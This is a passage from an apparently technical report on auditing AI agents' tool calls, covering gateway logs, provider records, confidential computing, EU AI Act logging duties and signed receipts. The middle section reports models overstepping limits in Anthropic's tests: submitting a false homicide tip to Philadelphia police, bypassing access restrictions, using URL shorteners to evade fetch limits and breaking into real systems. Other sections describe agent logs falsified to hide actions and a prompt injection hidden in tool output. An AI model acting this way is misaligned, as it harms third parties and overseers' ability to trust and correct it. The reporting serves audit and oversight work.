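The gateway can identify the clerk who made the call, but the vendor may not be able to. The gateway can't simply forward the clerk's token, because the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbid a server from accepting a token issued for a different server. MCP's security guidance gives audit trails as one reason, since forwarded tokens can make requests appear to come from the wrong source in the logs of the service behind the server.

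The simplest alternative is a service account, a single account that the gateway uses for every employee. The vendor's log then shows the same company account for all their uploads. If the vendor reported a suspicious transfer, the company would have to find the matching entry in its own log to identify the employee. The vendor also couldn't apply different permissions to different employees.

The gateway could instead store a separate token for each employee. The vendor's log would then identify the clerk, but the gateway would hold a collection of long-lived credentials, often without a good way to replace or revoke them (tianpan.co, 2026). An intruder on the gateway could act as any employee. Tokens that expire quickly would reduce the risk, if the vendor supports them.

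Cloudflare's log includes the user's e-mail address as a standard field, and agentgateway can add details from the caller's token to its log. With these products, the person's identity is missing only from the next log along the path. AuthZed's *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance* argues that gateways remove the person's identity from the audit trail, which is true of a gateway that doesn't require employees to log in.

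AuthZed, which sells software for checking permissions, recommends treating the record of each permission check as the main audit log. Such a record would show that the clerk was allowed to upload payroll.csv, but not whether the upload happened. AuthZed also suggests using trace information to carry the person's identity, but the client supplies that information and nothing proves it is genuine.

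Cloudflare lets an automated agent connect with a service token instead of a user's login. If the monthly payroll upload ran that way, the log could identify the token but not the clerk who set up the job. Giving each job its own token, with a named owner, would make these entries easier to trace.

### Full payloads, redaction and hashes

The gateway can log every argument and result in full. An investigator could then search for payroll.csv and read what the agent requested. Like a detailed endpoint log, the log would also contain passwords and other private data. In the payroll example, the first result contains the temporary upload address. Anyone who read the log quickly enough could use it to upload a different file in place of the real one.

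Another danger, according to AuthZed, is that an attacker can hide instructions for a language model in a tool's output. If the company later uses a model to review the log, that model will read the instructions too.

Redaction removes sensitive values before the gateway stores the log entry. Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* describes an MCP server that hides the value of any argument whose name contains "password", "secret", "token", "key" or "credential". The server logs only a short summary of each successful result, such as the number of items.

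Zscaler accepts that this will hide some harmless values. An argument called `sort_key` would lose its value, for example. Missing a secret is more serious. The rule would not match an argument called `passphrase`, and it would not remove a password written into a destination address:

```
"destination": "sftp://acme-payroll:PASSWORD@files.partner.example/"
```

A scanner that examines values as well as names would catch more. Cloudflare (2026) offers an option that scans the data its gateway sends to MCP servers and blocks anything that looks sensitive. It also adds more detailed request logs, which also need protection.

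The company can store a hash, or fingerprint, of the arguments instead of the text. In a dispute, it can hash the arguments that someone claims the agent sent and compare the result with the log. The same arguments produce the same hash only if their text is identical, so the gateway has to put the JSON fields in a fixed order and remove optional spaces before hashing.

Hashes protect only values that are hard to guess. Suppose the log contains the hash of one person's salary, a whole number between 20,000 and 200,000. There are 180,001 possibilities, and a laptop can hash all of them in under a second and find the one that matches. Storing a random value with each hash, a common protection for passwords, doesn't prevent this, because an attacker who can read the log can read the random value too.

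The hash of a whole file is much safer but can still reveal some of its contents. Someone who had last month's payroll.csv and knew that only one salary had changed could insert each possible salary and hash the file until the hashes matched. Trying all 180,001 versions of a 2 MB file would take about six minutes at one gigabyte a second.

A keyed hash, such as HMAC, prevents both attacks. It combines the data with a secret key, so an attacker who has only the log can't test guesses. Anyone with the key can still test them, so the company should store the key away from the log and keep it from staff who routinely read the log.

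| What the gateway stores | Can an investigator search for payroll.csv? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full arguments and results | Yes | The log becomes a store of secrets |
| Redacted text | Yes, if the rule keeps file names | The rule misses some secrets |
| Plain hash | Only by testing an exact guess | Anyone with the log can test guesses |
| Keyed hash | Only by testing an exact guess with the key | Losing the key makes the hashes useless |

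A combination works better than any one of these. For `upload_file`, the gateway could store the file name, size and destination host as text, along with a keyed hash of the complete arguments. It would drop the rest of the arguments and the temporary address. An administrator would have to choose the fields for each tool, but any argument the vendor added later would stay out of the readable log until someone reviewed it.

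This limits what the log reveals, but the gateway still handles everything in plaintext, as an SSH gateway does. It may also hold credentials for every connected service. In this example, the contents of payroll.csv bypass the gateway only because the agent uploads the file to a separate address. If the tool accepted the file's contents as an argument, every salary would pass through the gateway.

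## Records held by the model provider

The model provider normally has the tool call even when an MCP gateway records nothing, as when an agent runs sftp in a shell or uses a tool on the provider's servers. The provider's model writes the call, and the agent program then sends back the result. TLS encrypts the call and the result in transit, but the provider decrypts them to run the model. It can therefore log tool calls made by any of the four routes, even from a laptop on a home network.

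If the company runs a model on its own servers, no provider log exists, and the company has to record the prompts and replies itself.

### Requested calls and completed uploads

When the agent uploads payroll.csv with sftp, two messages matter to an auditor. A provider's record of them might look like this illustrative one:

```
15:20:06  sent to agent        run_shell "echo 'put payroll.csv
                               /incoming/' | sftp -b - acme-payroll@..."
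15:20:09  received from agent  "exit code 0"
```

The first message shows only that the model requested the upload. The clerk may have refused permission, or the connection may have failed. If the second message never arrives, the provider can't tell whether the upload failed or the agent program crashed after a successful one.

The second message is the agent program's own report. A modified program could send "exit code 0" without running anything, and the provider couldn't check, because the SFTP connection doesn't pass through its servers. The provider also receives nothing when cron runs a script that the agent wrote weeks earlier, since no model is involved. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* warns that a transcript from a user's computer covers only the exchange with Claude, "not what occurred on the device".

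The provider knows much more about tools that it runs itself. Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguishes client-side tools, such as the shell and text-editor tools, from those that run on Anthropic's machines, such as code execution. If a hosted tool can make outgoing connections and sends payroll.csv to the partner, the provider can log that connection directly. The partner may be the only other party with a record of it.

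Similarly, when a customer uses Anthropic's MCP connector, Anthropic's servers call the remote MCP server. The customer's gateway can't record the call unless someone has given the connector the gateway's address.

### What Anthropic's customers can retrieve

A provider's log helps the company only if the company can get a copy. Anthropic's business customers can use its Compliance API, which offers two main kinds of record.

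The Activity Feed is a conventional audit log. The sample entry in Anthropic's *Compliance API* lists the time, the user's e-mail address, the network address, the program and the type of event, in this case the creation of a chat. Entries appear within a minute, and Anthropic keeps them for six years. They contain no prompts or replies, so the feed alone couldn't show that an agent had sent payroll.csv anywhere.

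Session transcripts include tool calls, with their arguments and results. Anthropic records these transcripts as requests reach its servers, without installing anything on the clerk's computer, so a clerk who switched off the agent program's event log would still leave a transcript.

By default, the Compliance API shortens each tool call's input and each piece of text in a result to 10,000 bytes. The sftp command is short enough to appear in full. If Claude read all 2,000,000 bytes of payroll.csv, the transcript would contain the first 0.5% of the file, enough for dozens of salaries. The company can ask for up to about 1 MiB, roughly half the file.

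| Record | Tool arguments? | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity Feed | No | 6 years |
| Transcripts of sessions on users' computers | Yes | 6 years by default; the company can set its own period |
| Transcripts of Cowork sessions in Anthropic's cloud | Yes | No default period |
| Agents that use an API key | Not available through the Compliance API | Depends on the model and the contract |

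Anthropic captures a session on the clerk's computer only if the clerk is signed in with the company's Claude Enterprise account. The Compliance API has no transcript if Claude Code uses an API key, connects through another company's cloud platform, or runs in Anthropic's cloud. For those sessions, the company needs the events that Claude Code itself can export.

The transcripts also omit tool definitions and MCP server settings, so an auditor might find a call to `upload_file` without learning that the tool belonged to tools.vendor.example.

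Users can delete some of the evidence. If the clerk deletes a Cowork session that ran in the cloud, neither the company nor its auditor can recover the transcript from Anthropic. A company that wants to keep these sessions has to export them soon after they happen.

Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* says that the interface returns neither a total count nor a checksum to confirm that an export is complete. It recommends that customers log each export's start point, end point and number of records, and store a hash of each record. The hashes would reveal later changes to the customer's copy, but not records missing from Anthropic's copy.

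Each query to the Compliance API also adds an entry to the Activity Feed, so the company can check who has been searching its employees' sessions. An administrator can turn the API off, which adds an entry too, but the company permanently loses most records of activity from the time it is off. The feed also records when Anthropic employees access a customer's data.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI has offered ChatGPT Enterprise customers a compliance interface for retrieving conversations since 2024. In 2025, when software used OpenAI's models directly through the Responses API, OpenAI stored each response for 30 days by default, including the arguments of any tool call, and the customer could fetch it by its identifier. The separate audit log for the API covered administrative actions, such as creating a key, but not the content of requests.

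According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can choose how long OpenAI keeps their data and can control their own encryption keys. A company should test its setup by having an agent upload a harmless file and searching the exported records for the file's name.

Microsoft records the use of its Copilot assistant in Purview, its compliance service. In 2025, a Purview audit entry identified the user, the application and the files Copilot had accessed, but did not include the text of the conversation. Investigators had to retrieve the text through Microsoft's legal-search tool. The standard retention period for audit entries was 180 days, which is too short for a yearly audit.

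Microsoft also sells access to other companies' models through Foundry. Anthropic processes the data for Claude in Foundry, whereas Amazon processes the data on Amazon Bedrock. A company that buys a model through a cloud platform therefore has to find out whether the platform or the model's developer holds the records before it needs them.

### Zero data retention

Some customers pay for a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider discards the prompt and the reply after processing each request. This protects any salaries in the conversation from a later break-in at the provider, but it also removes a record that neither the clerk nor malware on the clerk's computer could have edited. The Compliance API excludes sessions on users' computers if the sessions are covered by such an agreement.

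These agreements have many exceptions. Under the older version of Anthropic's agreement, the company still keeps data from hosted code execution for up to 30 days, and files uploaded through a separate interface remain until they expire or someone deletes them. An employee can use these features without being warned that the agreement doesn't cover them. If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a session, the company may keep its contents for up to two years.

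OpenAI's agreements also have exceptions. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* points out that stored files and conversations follow other rules, and that the owner of an outside MCP server decides how long to keep the data it receives. If the agent sends payroll details to tools.vendor.example, the vendor may keep them for years regardless of the company's agreement with OpenAI.

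Anthropic restricted zero retention for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic now keeps prompts and replies for these models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. It argues that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text by default. When a reviewer gets access through an approved route, a log that the reviewer can't alter records the access.

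OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a proposed way to search for such patterns without OpenAI keeping a readable copy. The customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with the customer's key. Automated systems examine related requests together and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

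Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own keys. Anthropic's software searches the data for misuse and sends any alerts to the customer. The customer then has to provide the staff to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes.

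This arrangement could give the company a provider's record under its own control. But its purpose is to detect misuse, and Anthropic calls the data it writes to the customer's storage "Sealed Safety Data". The company should check that it can search this data for payroll.csv before relying on it as an audit trail.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident that Anthropic reported in October 2026 shows that a stored record is of little use until someone reads it. On 18 July, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

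Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the submission until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was made. Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover it, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The police found the tip in the website's files, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. In October, Anthropic could still identify the model, the date and the task, so it must have kept some record of the session. Either organisation could have found the tip in July if someone had known to look for it.

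The case was one of several that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using URL-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

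A shortened URL contains the shortening service's name and a code, but not the final destination. Searching tool calls for a forbidden website's name would therefore miss a call that used a shortened URL, unless the tool also logged the address it was redirected to.

An earlier investigation shows that such records are hard to search thoroughly. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. It believed the scan had included every transcript involving internet access. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the scan missed a separate batch of transcripts, and that a wider scan found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

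A company can select transcripts by internet access only if it has an accurate list of the sessions that had access. In these tests, a misconfiguration connected models to the internet even though their instructions said they had no access. A company that searched only the sessions of "approved upload agents" could miss relevant sessions for the same reason.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* illustrates the scale of a provider's records. Someone who read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read them all. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and a filter that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless transcripts would still produce about 4,800 false alarms.

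*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic now uses to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because the model's task already involved real websites. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic took the more direct step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

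The payroll company has an easier problem, because it knows where the file is supposed to go. A program could read each day's transcripts, extract the destination of every upload and compare it with a list of partners. An administrator would then learn of an upload to an unknown server the next morning instead of at the yearly audit. The program should treat a shortened address or a script with no visible destination as unknown.

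### Confidential computing

Providers are also developing ways to run a model without being able to read the conversation. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of customers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) describes it as an early test with no announced price. It relies on confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps a program's data secret from the owner of the machine. In general, such a service works like this:

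1. The processor sets up an isolated environment and encrypts its memory with keys that never leave the chip. The machine's operating system and administrators can't read the contents.
2. The hardware calculates a hash of the software in the environment. It signs the hash, together with a new public key from that software, using a private key protected by the hardware.
3. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects. This check is called remote attestation.
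4. The customer's program encrypts the prompt so that only the software in the environment can decrypt it.
5. The model runs inside the environment, and the software encrypts the reply for the customer.

Models usually run on graphics processors, so those need the same protection. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's customers can have the security of the isolated hardware independently verified.

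If the isolation works, the provider's log can't include tool calls. The provider would probably still record enough to send a bill, as in this illustrative entry:

```
time=2026-12-01T15:20:03Z account=company.example
model=example-large input_tokens=14200 output_tokens=310
```

This is little more than the forward proxy records. The provider couldn't hand over the command that sent payroll.csv, even under a court order. The company would have to keep its own copy, or the software in the isolated environment could encrypt a log to the company's public key. Cloudflare encrypts its SSH logs in a similar way, but its proxy can read the session first, which confidential computing is meant to prevent.

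If a hosted tool in the isolated environment sent payroll.csv to the partner, the provider's network could still record the partner's address and the amount of data sent, as with any encrypted connection.

Remote attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved version secretly copied prompts to a log, its hash would still match, so someone independent has to inspect the code. Each update changes the hash and may require another inspection. The customer also has to trust the chip maker, and an attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat the protection. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists software updates, incidents and customers' appeals among the challenges.

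A provider can't find incidents by searching conversations it can't read. If a customer's agent using Private Inference submitted a false tip to the police, OpenAI couldn't find it by scanning old transcripts. Only the customer or the police could find it, and the customer would need to have kept a log.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

A company in the European Union may have a legal duty to keep some of these records. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Three provisions matter here:

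| Provision | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system's provider, through the design of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | The system's provider | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system | Keep the logs that are under its control for at least six months |

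In Articles 12 and 19, the "provider" is whoever develops the high-risk system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. This is not necessarily the model provider. If a software company builds a recruitment agent on OpenAI's model and sells it, that company is normally the provider. An employer that uses the agent is the deployer.

An agent that only sends payroll.csv to a partner would probably not be high-risk, but one that used employees' performance data to decide on promotions probably would be, because the Act lists such decisions. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but for most of these systems it doesn't prescribe the fields of a log entry. A log without tool arguments might not meet that requirement for an agent whose main risk is sending data to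 the wrong place.

These duties don't apply yet. Amendments made in 2026 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

If a provider keeps records for only 30 days, a deployer that must keep the same information for six months would need to export them before they are deleted or generate its own. A zero-retention agreement with the provider doesn't excuse the deployer from keeping the logs it controls, such as those from its gateway or its employees' computers.

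The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose of processing it requires, but sets no general time limit. The six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act is subject to other EU and national law, particularly data-protection law.

Anthropic keeps transcripts from users' computers for six years by default. The company could find that period hard to justify under the GDPR if it needs only to prove where its payroll file went, because the transcripts may also contain salaries and employees' private questions. It could export to its own archive only the few fields needed to trace the file, then set a shorter period for the transcripts. The exported record would still identify the clerk, so the company would need a reason for keeping it and a date for deleting it.

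## Receipts signed by the service that receives the call

An agent program that logs its own tool calls can leave some of them out. If a company suspects its agent of sending payroll.csv to the wrong place, the agent it suspects also wrote the log. A firm that hosts agents for its customers has even more control, because it can edit the agent, its log and any monitoring software on the same machines.

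Some developers try to solve this with cryptography that reveals changes to a log. Others have another party write the record, most obviously the service that receives the call.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the agent's log of the payroll upload has three entries (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| Entry | Event | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
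|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads payroll.csv | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Agent uploads payroll.csv to files.partner.example | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Agent reports back to the clerk | 7be2 | d905 |

If someone later changes the destination in entry 2, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the 7be2 in entry 3. But calculating a hash requires no secret, so the same person could recalculate the hashes of entries 2 and 3 and produce a new, consistent chain. To detect that, somebody outside needs a copy of the latest hash from before the change, d905.

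The last entry also needs that outside copy because no later entry contains its hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone revealed them at every position except the final entry.

Checking entry 1 against d905 means working through the rest of the chain. A Merkle tree makes this quicker by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. With three entries, one common method uses the last one twice:

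```
L1 = hash(entry 1)    A    = hash(L1, L2)
L2 = hash(entry 2)    B    = hash(L3, L3)
L3 = hash(entry 3)    root = hash(A, B)
```

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the log's owner gives an auditor the entry, L1 and B. The auditor, who already has the root, hashes the entry to get L2, calculates A from L1 and L2, and then calculates the root from A and B. If the result matches the root the auditor already had, the entry is in the log. The auditor never sees entries 1 and 3. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes.

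Bindschaedler and colleagues built Agent Flight Recorder, a system that combines the two methods and periodically publishes a root on a public blockchain. Two companies in a dispute can then check an entry without first agreeing on whom to trust with the root, and can detect an operator who shows each of them a different version of the log. The blockchain receives only hashes, and they estimated that recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network. An intruder can still rewrite whatever the agent has logged since the last published root. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude recording every event from the system's goals.

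### Why a valid log can be incomplete

If the agent program never writes entry 2, the report to the clerk becomes the second entry, with a41c as its previous hash, and the chain is still valid. A Merkle tree of the two entries is also valid, and publishing its root only makes later changes to the incomplete log detectable.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this into a proof about what an auditor can conclude. The proof uses an agent that sends e-mails, but it works equally well for the claim that the agent sent payroll.csv only to the partner. Consider two possible histories:

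| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Sent the file to the partner | Sent the file to the partner, then to a private server |
| What the agent logged | The upload to the partner | The upload to the partner |
| Signatures and hash chain | Valid | Valid |
| The claim | True | False |

An auditor who reads only the agent's log has the same evidence in both cases, so any fixed rule must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signing the entries or giving an outsider a copy of the latest hash doesn't help, because an upload that was never logged affects neither the signatures nor the hash.

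The argument applies to many products sold as "tamper-proof" audit trails. One authentic entry showing an upload to a private server would disprove the claim, even if the rest of the log were missing, but supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any other upload.

In Zhao's teaching example, a signed and chained log lists three external e-mails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The log passes every cryptographic check. The fourth e-mail doesn't prove that the agent misbehaved, since a person may have used the account. For each important kind of action, Zhao recommends naming a "second writer", a party outside the agent's control that keeps its own record. The two records should then be regularly checked against each other, in both directions.

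### An experiment with 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that tested such a second record. The researchers added a hash chain to the log that aider, a coding agent, keeps of its own work. They then modified aider to write false logs in 28 runs. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In the other 14, it added a sentence the model had never written, saying that every test had passed.

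The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, which was inevitable because the chain covers whatever the program writes, true or false.

The researchers had also kept a separate log, which the agent program was not supposed to alter. It recorded all traffic between the agent program and the model, the processes started, and the files changed on the computer. One check looked for text in the separate log that was missing from aider's log, and found all 14 omitted replies. A second check looked for text that appeared only in aider's log, and found all 14 invented sentences. Neither check flagged any of 28 unmodified aider logs.

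This was an easy test because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the rules for comparing the logs before running three agent programs 84 times. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the unaltered logs.

Reading the agent's log more carefully is a poor substitute for signed receipts. In another of their tests, the best model flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones. A majority vote of human readers flagged 37% and 10%.

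Logs can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that in 19 of 28 runs, its logs lacked tool calls the model had requested. The rejected calls never ran, but an auditor couldn't have known from the log that the model had requested them.

The outside log in these tests resembles a model provider's transcript combined with endpoint probes. A provider's transcript alone would not always be enough. In another test, the researchers made an agent program change a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record of the model's traffic contained the same false result. The process record exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, because it included the test program's real exit code.

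### Receipts from the agent's side

A receipt is a signed record of one action. Several systems produce receipts on the agent's side of the connection. These receipts protect against some problems, but not against a dishonest operator.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to detect false reports of tool calls in a model's output. The agent program runs each tool and signs a receipt with a key that the model doesn't have. If the model writes to the clerk that it has uploaded payroll.csv but it called no tool, the program finds no matching receipt and flags the statement. In a benchmark of 1,800 constructed scenarios, the method caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened.

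This protects the clerk from the model's mistakes, but the company still has to trust the agent program. The receipts use HMAC, a keyed hash, so anyone with the key to check a receipt can also forge one. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the software running and logging the agent is honest.

The software described in *Epistemic Guard* (2026) runs the recorder in a separate process, because a recorder inside the agent program shares the agent's memory. It also distinguishes calls that the tool server rejected before running them from calls that were running when the server crashed. After a crash, the partner may already have the file. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an IETF draft rather than an adopted standard, typically places the signer in a proxy between the agent and the tool server. In both designs, whoever runs the agent can usually run the recorder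 too.

### How Sello works

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the call should sign the receipt. Its protocol, Sello, borrows an idea from Apple's Find My network, in which strangers' iPhones report a lost tag's location in a form that only the tag's owner can decrypt.

Suppose a hosting firm runs the company's agent, which uses the file-transfer tool at tools.vendor.example. In Sello's terms, the company is the owner, the hosting firm is the operator and the tool vendor is the service. Before the agent starts, the company creates an encryption key pair and keeps the private key. A token issuer then gives the agent a signed authorization token containing the company's public key and the addresses of one or more public logs.

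When the agent finishes uploading payroll.csv, the following happens:

1. The agent calls `finish_upload` and presents its token.
2. The vendor checks the issuer's signature on the token and carries out the call.
3. The vendor writes a receipt stating what it received, what it returned and whether the call succeeded.
4. The vendor encrypts the receipt to the company's public key with HPKE, the method Cloudflare uses for its SSH logs.
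5. The vendor signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key and submits it to a public log.
6. The log adds the receipt to a Merkle tree and returns a proof that it is there. Independent witnesses sign the tree's root, so the log's operator can't quietly rewrite old entries.

The vendor learns whose key to use from the token. If the agent supplied the key instead, a compromised agent could supply an attacker's, and the company would be unable to read its own receipts. The agent can't change the key inside the token without invalidating the issuer's signature. This protection fails if the hosting firm also issues the tokens, because it could issue one containing a different key.

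The company finds its receipts by hashing the token and searching the public log for that hash, which Sello calls the token reference. It checks the Merkle proof, looks up the vendor's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt.

Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent, the operator's machines, the network path and all the operator's logs. The attacker can also read the public log and submit false entries to it. But the attacker can't forge a valid receipt without a service's signing key, or read one without the owner's private key. The design also assumes at least one service the agent calls is honest.

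The company also has to trust the registry's operator, who could list a false key for tools.vendor.example and sign receipts in the vendor's name. Figuera describes the current registry, a signed file, as a stopgap.

Sello also has a rule for stolen signing keys, which uses the time the log added a receipt, not the date written inside. Suppose a thief steals the vendor's key on 3 December and the vendor revokes it on 5 December. If the thief signs a false receipt on 6 December and dates it 1 December, the company rejects it because the log added it after the key was revoked. A false receipt that reached the log on 4 December would still pass.

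The cryptography adds little overhead. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. The standard signed receipt is 467 bytes, however large the tool's input or output. The timing tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so they exclude the network delay of a real one. A service can submit the receipt in the background so the agent doesn't have to wait, but a crash before the submission finishes could lose the receipt.

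### The receipt for payroll.csv

The vendor's receipt might look like this, with illustrative values and simplified field names:

```
Readable by anyone:
  signing key       key 3 of tools.vendor.example
  token reference   5d20...
  log               https://log1.example.com

Readable with the company's private key:
  agent             77f1...
  action            mcp.tools/call.finish_upload
  input hash        b3e8...
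  output hash       40c6...
  result            success
  time              2026-12-01T15:24:13Z
```

The receipt doesn't contain the name payroll.csv. Sello stores hashes of a call's arguments and result instead of their text, and the only argument of `finish_upload` is the short label for the pending upload. If the company's gateway logged the arguments, the company can hash them and compare the hash with the one in the receipt. A match would show that the vendor received the call exactly as the gateway recorded it. Without the gateway's log, the company learns only that the agent completed some upload.

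Sello lets a service add its own fields, so the vendor could include the file's name, size and hash. Because the vendor encrypts these fields, outsiders can't test guesses against the hashes the way they could with plain hashes in a readable log.

"Success" in the receipt, like "success" in the gateway's log, is only the vendor's claim, so a receipt for the delivery itself would have to come from the partner.

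### Who can read what

Sello hides the receipt from almost everyone, but it doesn't hide the call from the vendor:

| Party | What it can read |
|---|---|
| The company | The whole receipt |
| The tool vendor | The call, the result and payroll.csv itself, which it forwards |
| The agent's operator | The agent's own traffic, and which entries in the public log belong to its token |
| The public, including the log's operator | Which service signed, the token reference, and when the entry arrived |

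An auditor can also read a receipt if the company provides a separate viewing key, according to the Sello project's README. If the company loses its private key, it can no longer read its old receipts.

The public part can reveal how many calls an agent makes and when. If the agent uses the same token all year, anyone can count its calls to tools.vendor.example and notice a burst at the end of each month. The entries don't name the company, but a competitor who knew that it used this vendor might guess whose calls they were. Figuera suggests a search method that hides the query from the log's operator, but that wouldn't stop someone from downloading the whole log and counting the calls.

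Issuing a new token for each job would break the link between entries. The company would then need the hash of every token to find its receipts. The token issuer should record those hashes, because a dishonest operator could withhold a token from the company and so hide the receipts for every call made with it.

### When a receipt is missing

A missing receipt has several possible explanations. The agent may not have made the call, or it may have used a different account with the vendor. The vendor may have lost the receipt, or withheld it to help the operator hide the call. Or the receipt may be in the public log but missing from the search results.

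Only the last of these has a good technical solution. Figuera points out that a log could return ten valid receipts and withhold ten others, and every check on the returned receipts would succeed. To guard against this, the company can download the entire log and search it, or have services submit each receipt to several logs. A log could also sign a statement that its search results are complete.

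None of these methods can detect a call for which the vendor never issued a receipt. Zhao's argument applies here too, because a hidden call and no call leave the same public log. Figuera proposes that selected services send regular "heartbeat" receipts whether or not the agent calls them, so that a gap would suggest interference. But the operator could block some of that traffic, and a vendor could keep sending heartbeats while omitting the receipt for one call.

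Comparing receipts with the company's gateway log is more useful. If the gateway recorded `finish_upload` but there is no receipt, the company can ask the vendor why. If there is a receipt but no gateway entry, somebody may have used the agent's token to call the vendor directly. A dishonest vendor could also sign for a delivery that never happened, which is another reason to ask the partner for its own receipt.

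Receipts work much better for confirming expected transfers than for finding leaks. If an employee sends payroll.csv to a private server, the employee or an accomplice controls that server and will not publish a signed receipt. If the agent reads the file, copies it to a USB stick or deletes it, there is no outside receiver, so only the computer the agent runs on can produce a record.

### Persuading services to sign

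Figuera says that no services had adopted Sello in 2026 and that they had little reason to. The software was at an early stage. Sello's Python package, released as version 0.1.13 in June, could issue receipts, but reading them required a separate command-line program. The project's README listed checking proofs from Rekor, the public log that Figuera chose as a reference, as future work.

Figuera suggests three incentives: a law that requires receipts, payment systems that pay services only if they issue them, and customers who pay more for services that do. The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but not receipts signed by the service that receives the call. A contract is more realistic for the payroll company. The company could refuse to use a file-transfer vendor that doesn't sign receipts, although a small customer may not have enough influence to make the vendor agree.

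A service can sign receipts for the calls it receives without using Sello. Figuera's comparison of eight systems credits only Sello with signing by the receiving service, but Figuera also describes Signet, in which the tool server signs its responses with its own key. Signet has no public log, and the operator stores the receipts and could delete them. A vendor could improve on this by sending each signed receipt directly to the company, which would also avoid publicly revealing the volume and timing of calls.

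### The partner's SFTP server as a witness

When the agent uploads payroll.csv by SFTP, the partner's server is the obvious place to record the transfer. The server already decrypts the file, so signing its log entry would not expose the salaries to anyone new. The signature would also prevent the partner from later denying what it had recorded, or changing an entry before sending the company a copy.

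The partner's server signs the SSH key exchange, but that signature can't serve as a receipt because it covers no file names or data. Both ends then protect the session with shared keys, so the clerk's computer could fabricate a recording in which the server accepted the file. A saved SFTP session is therefore weak evidence if the partner disputes delivery.

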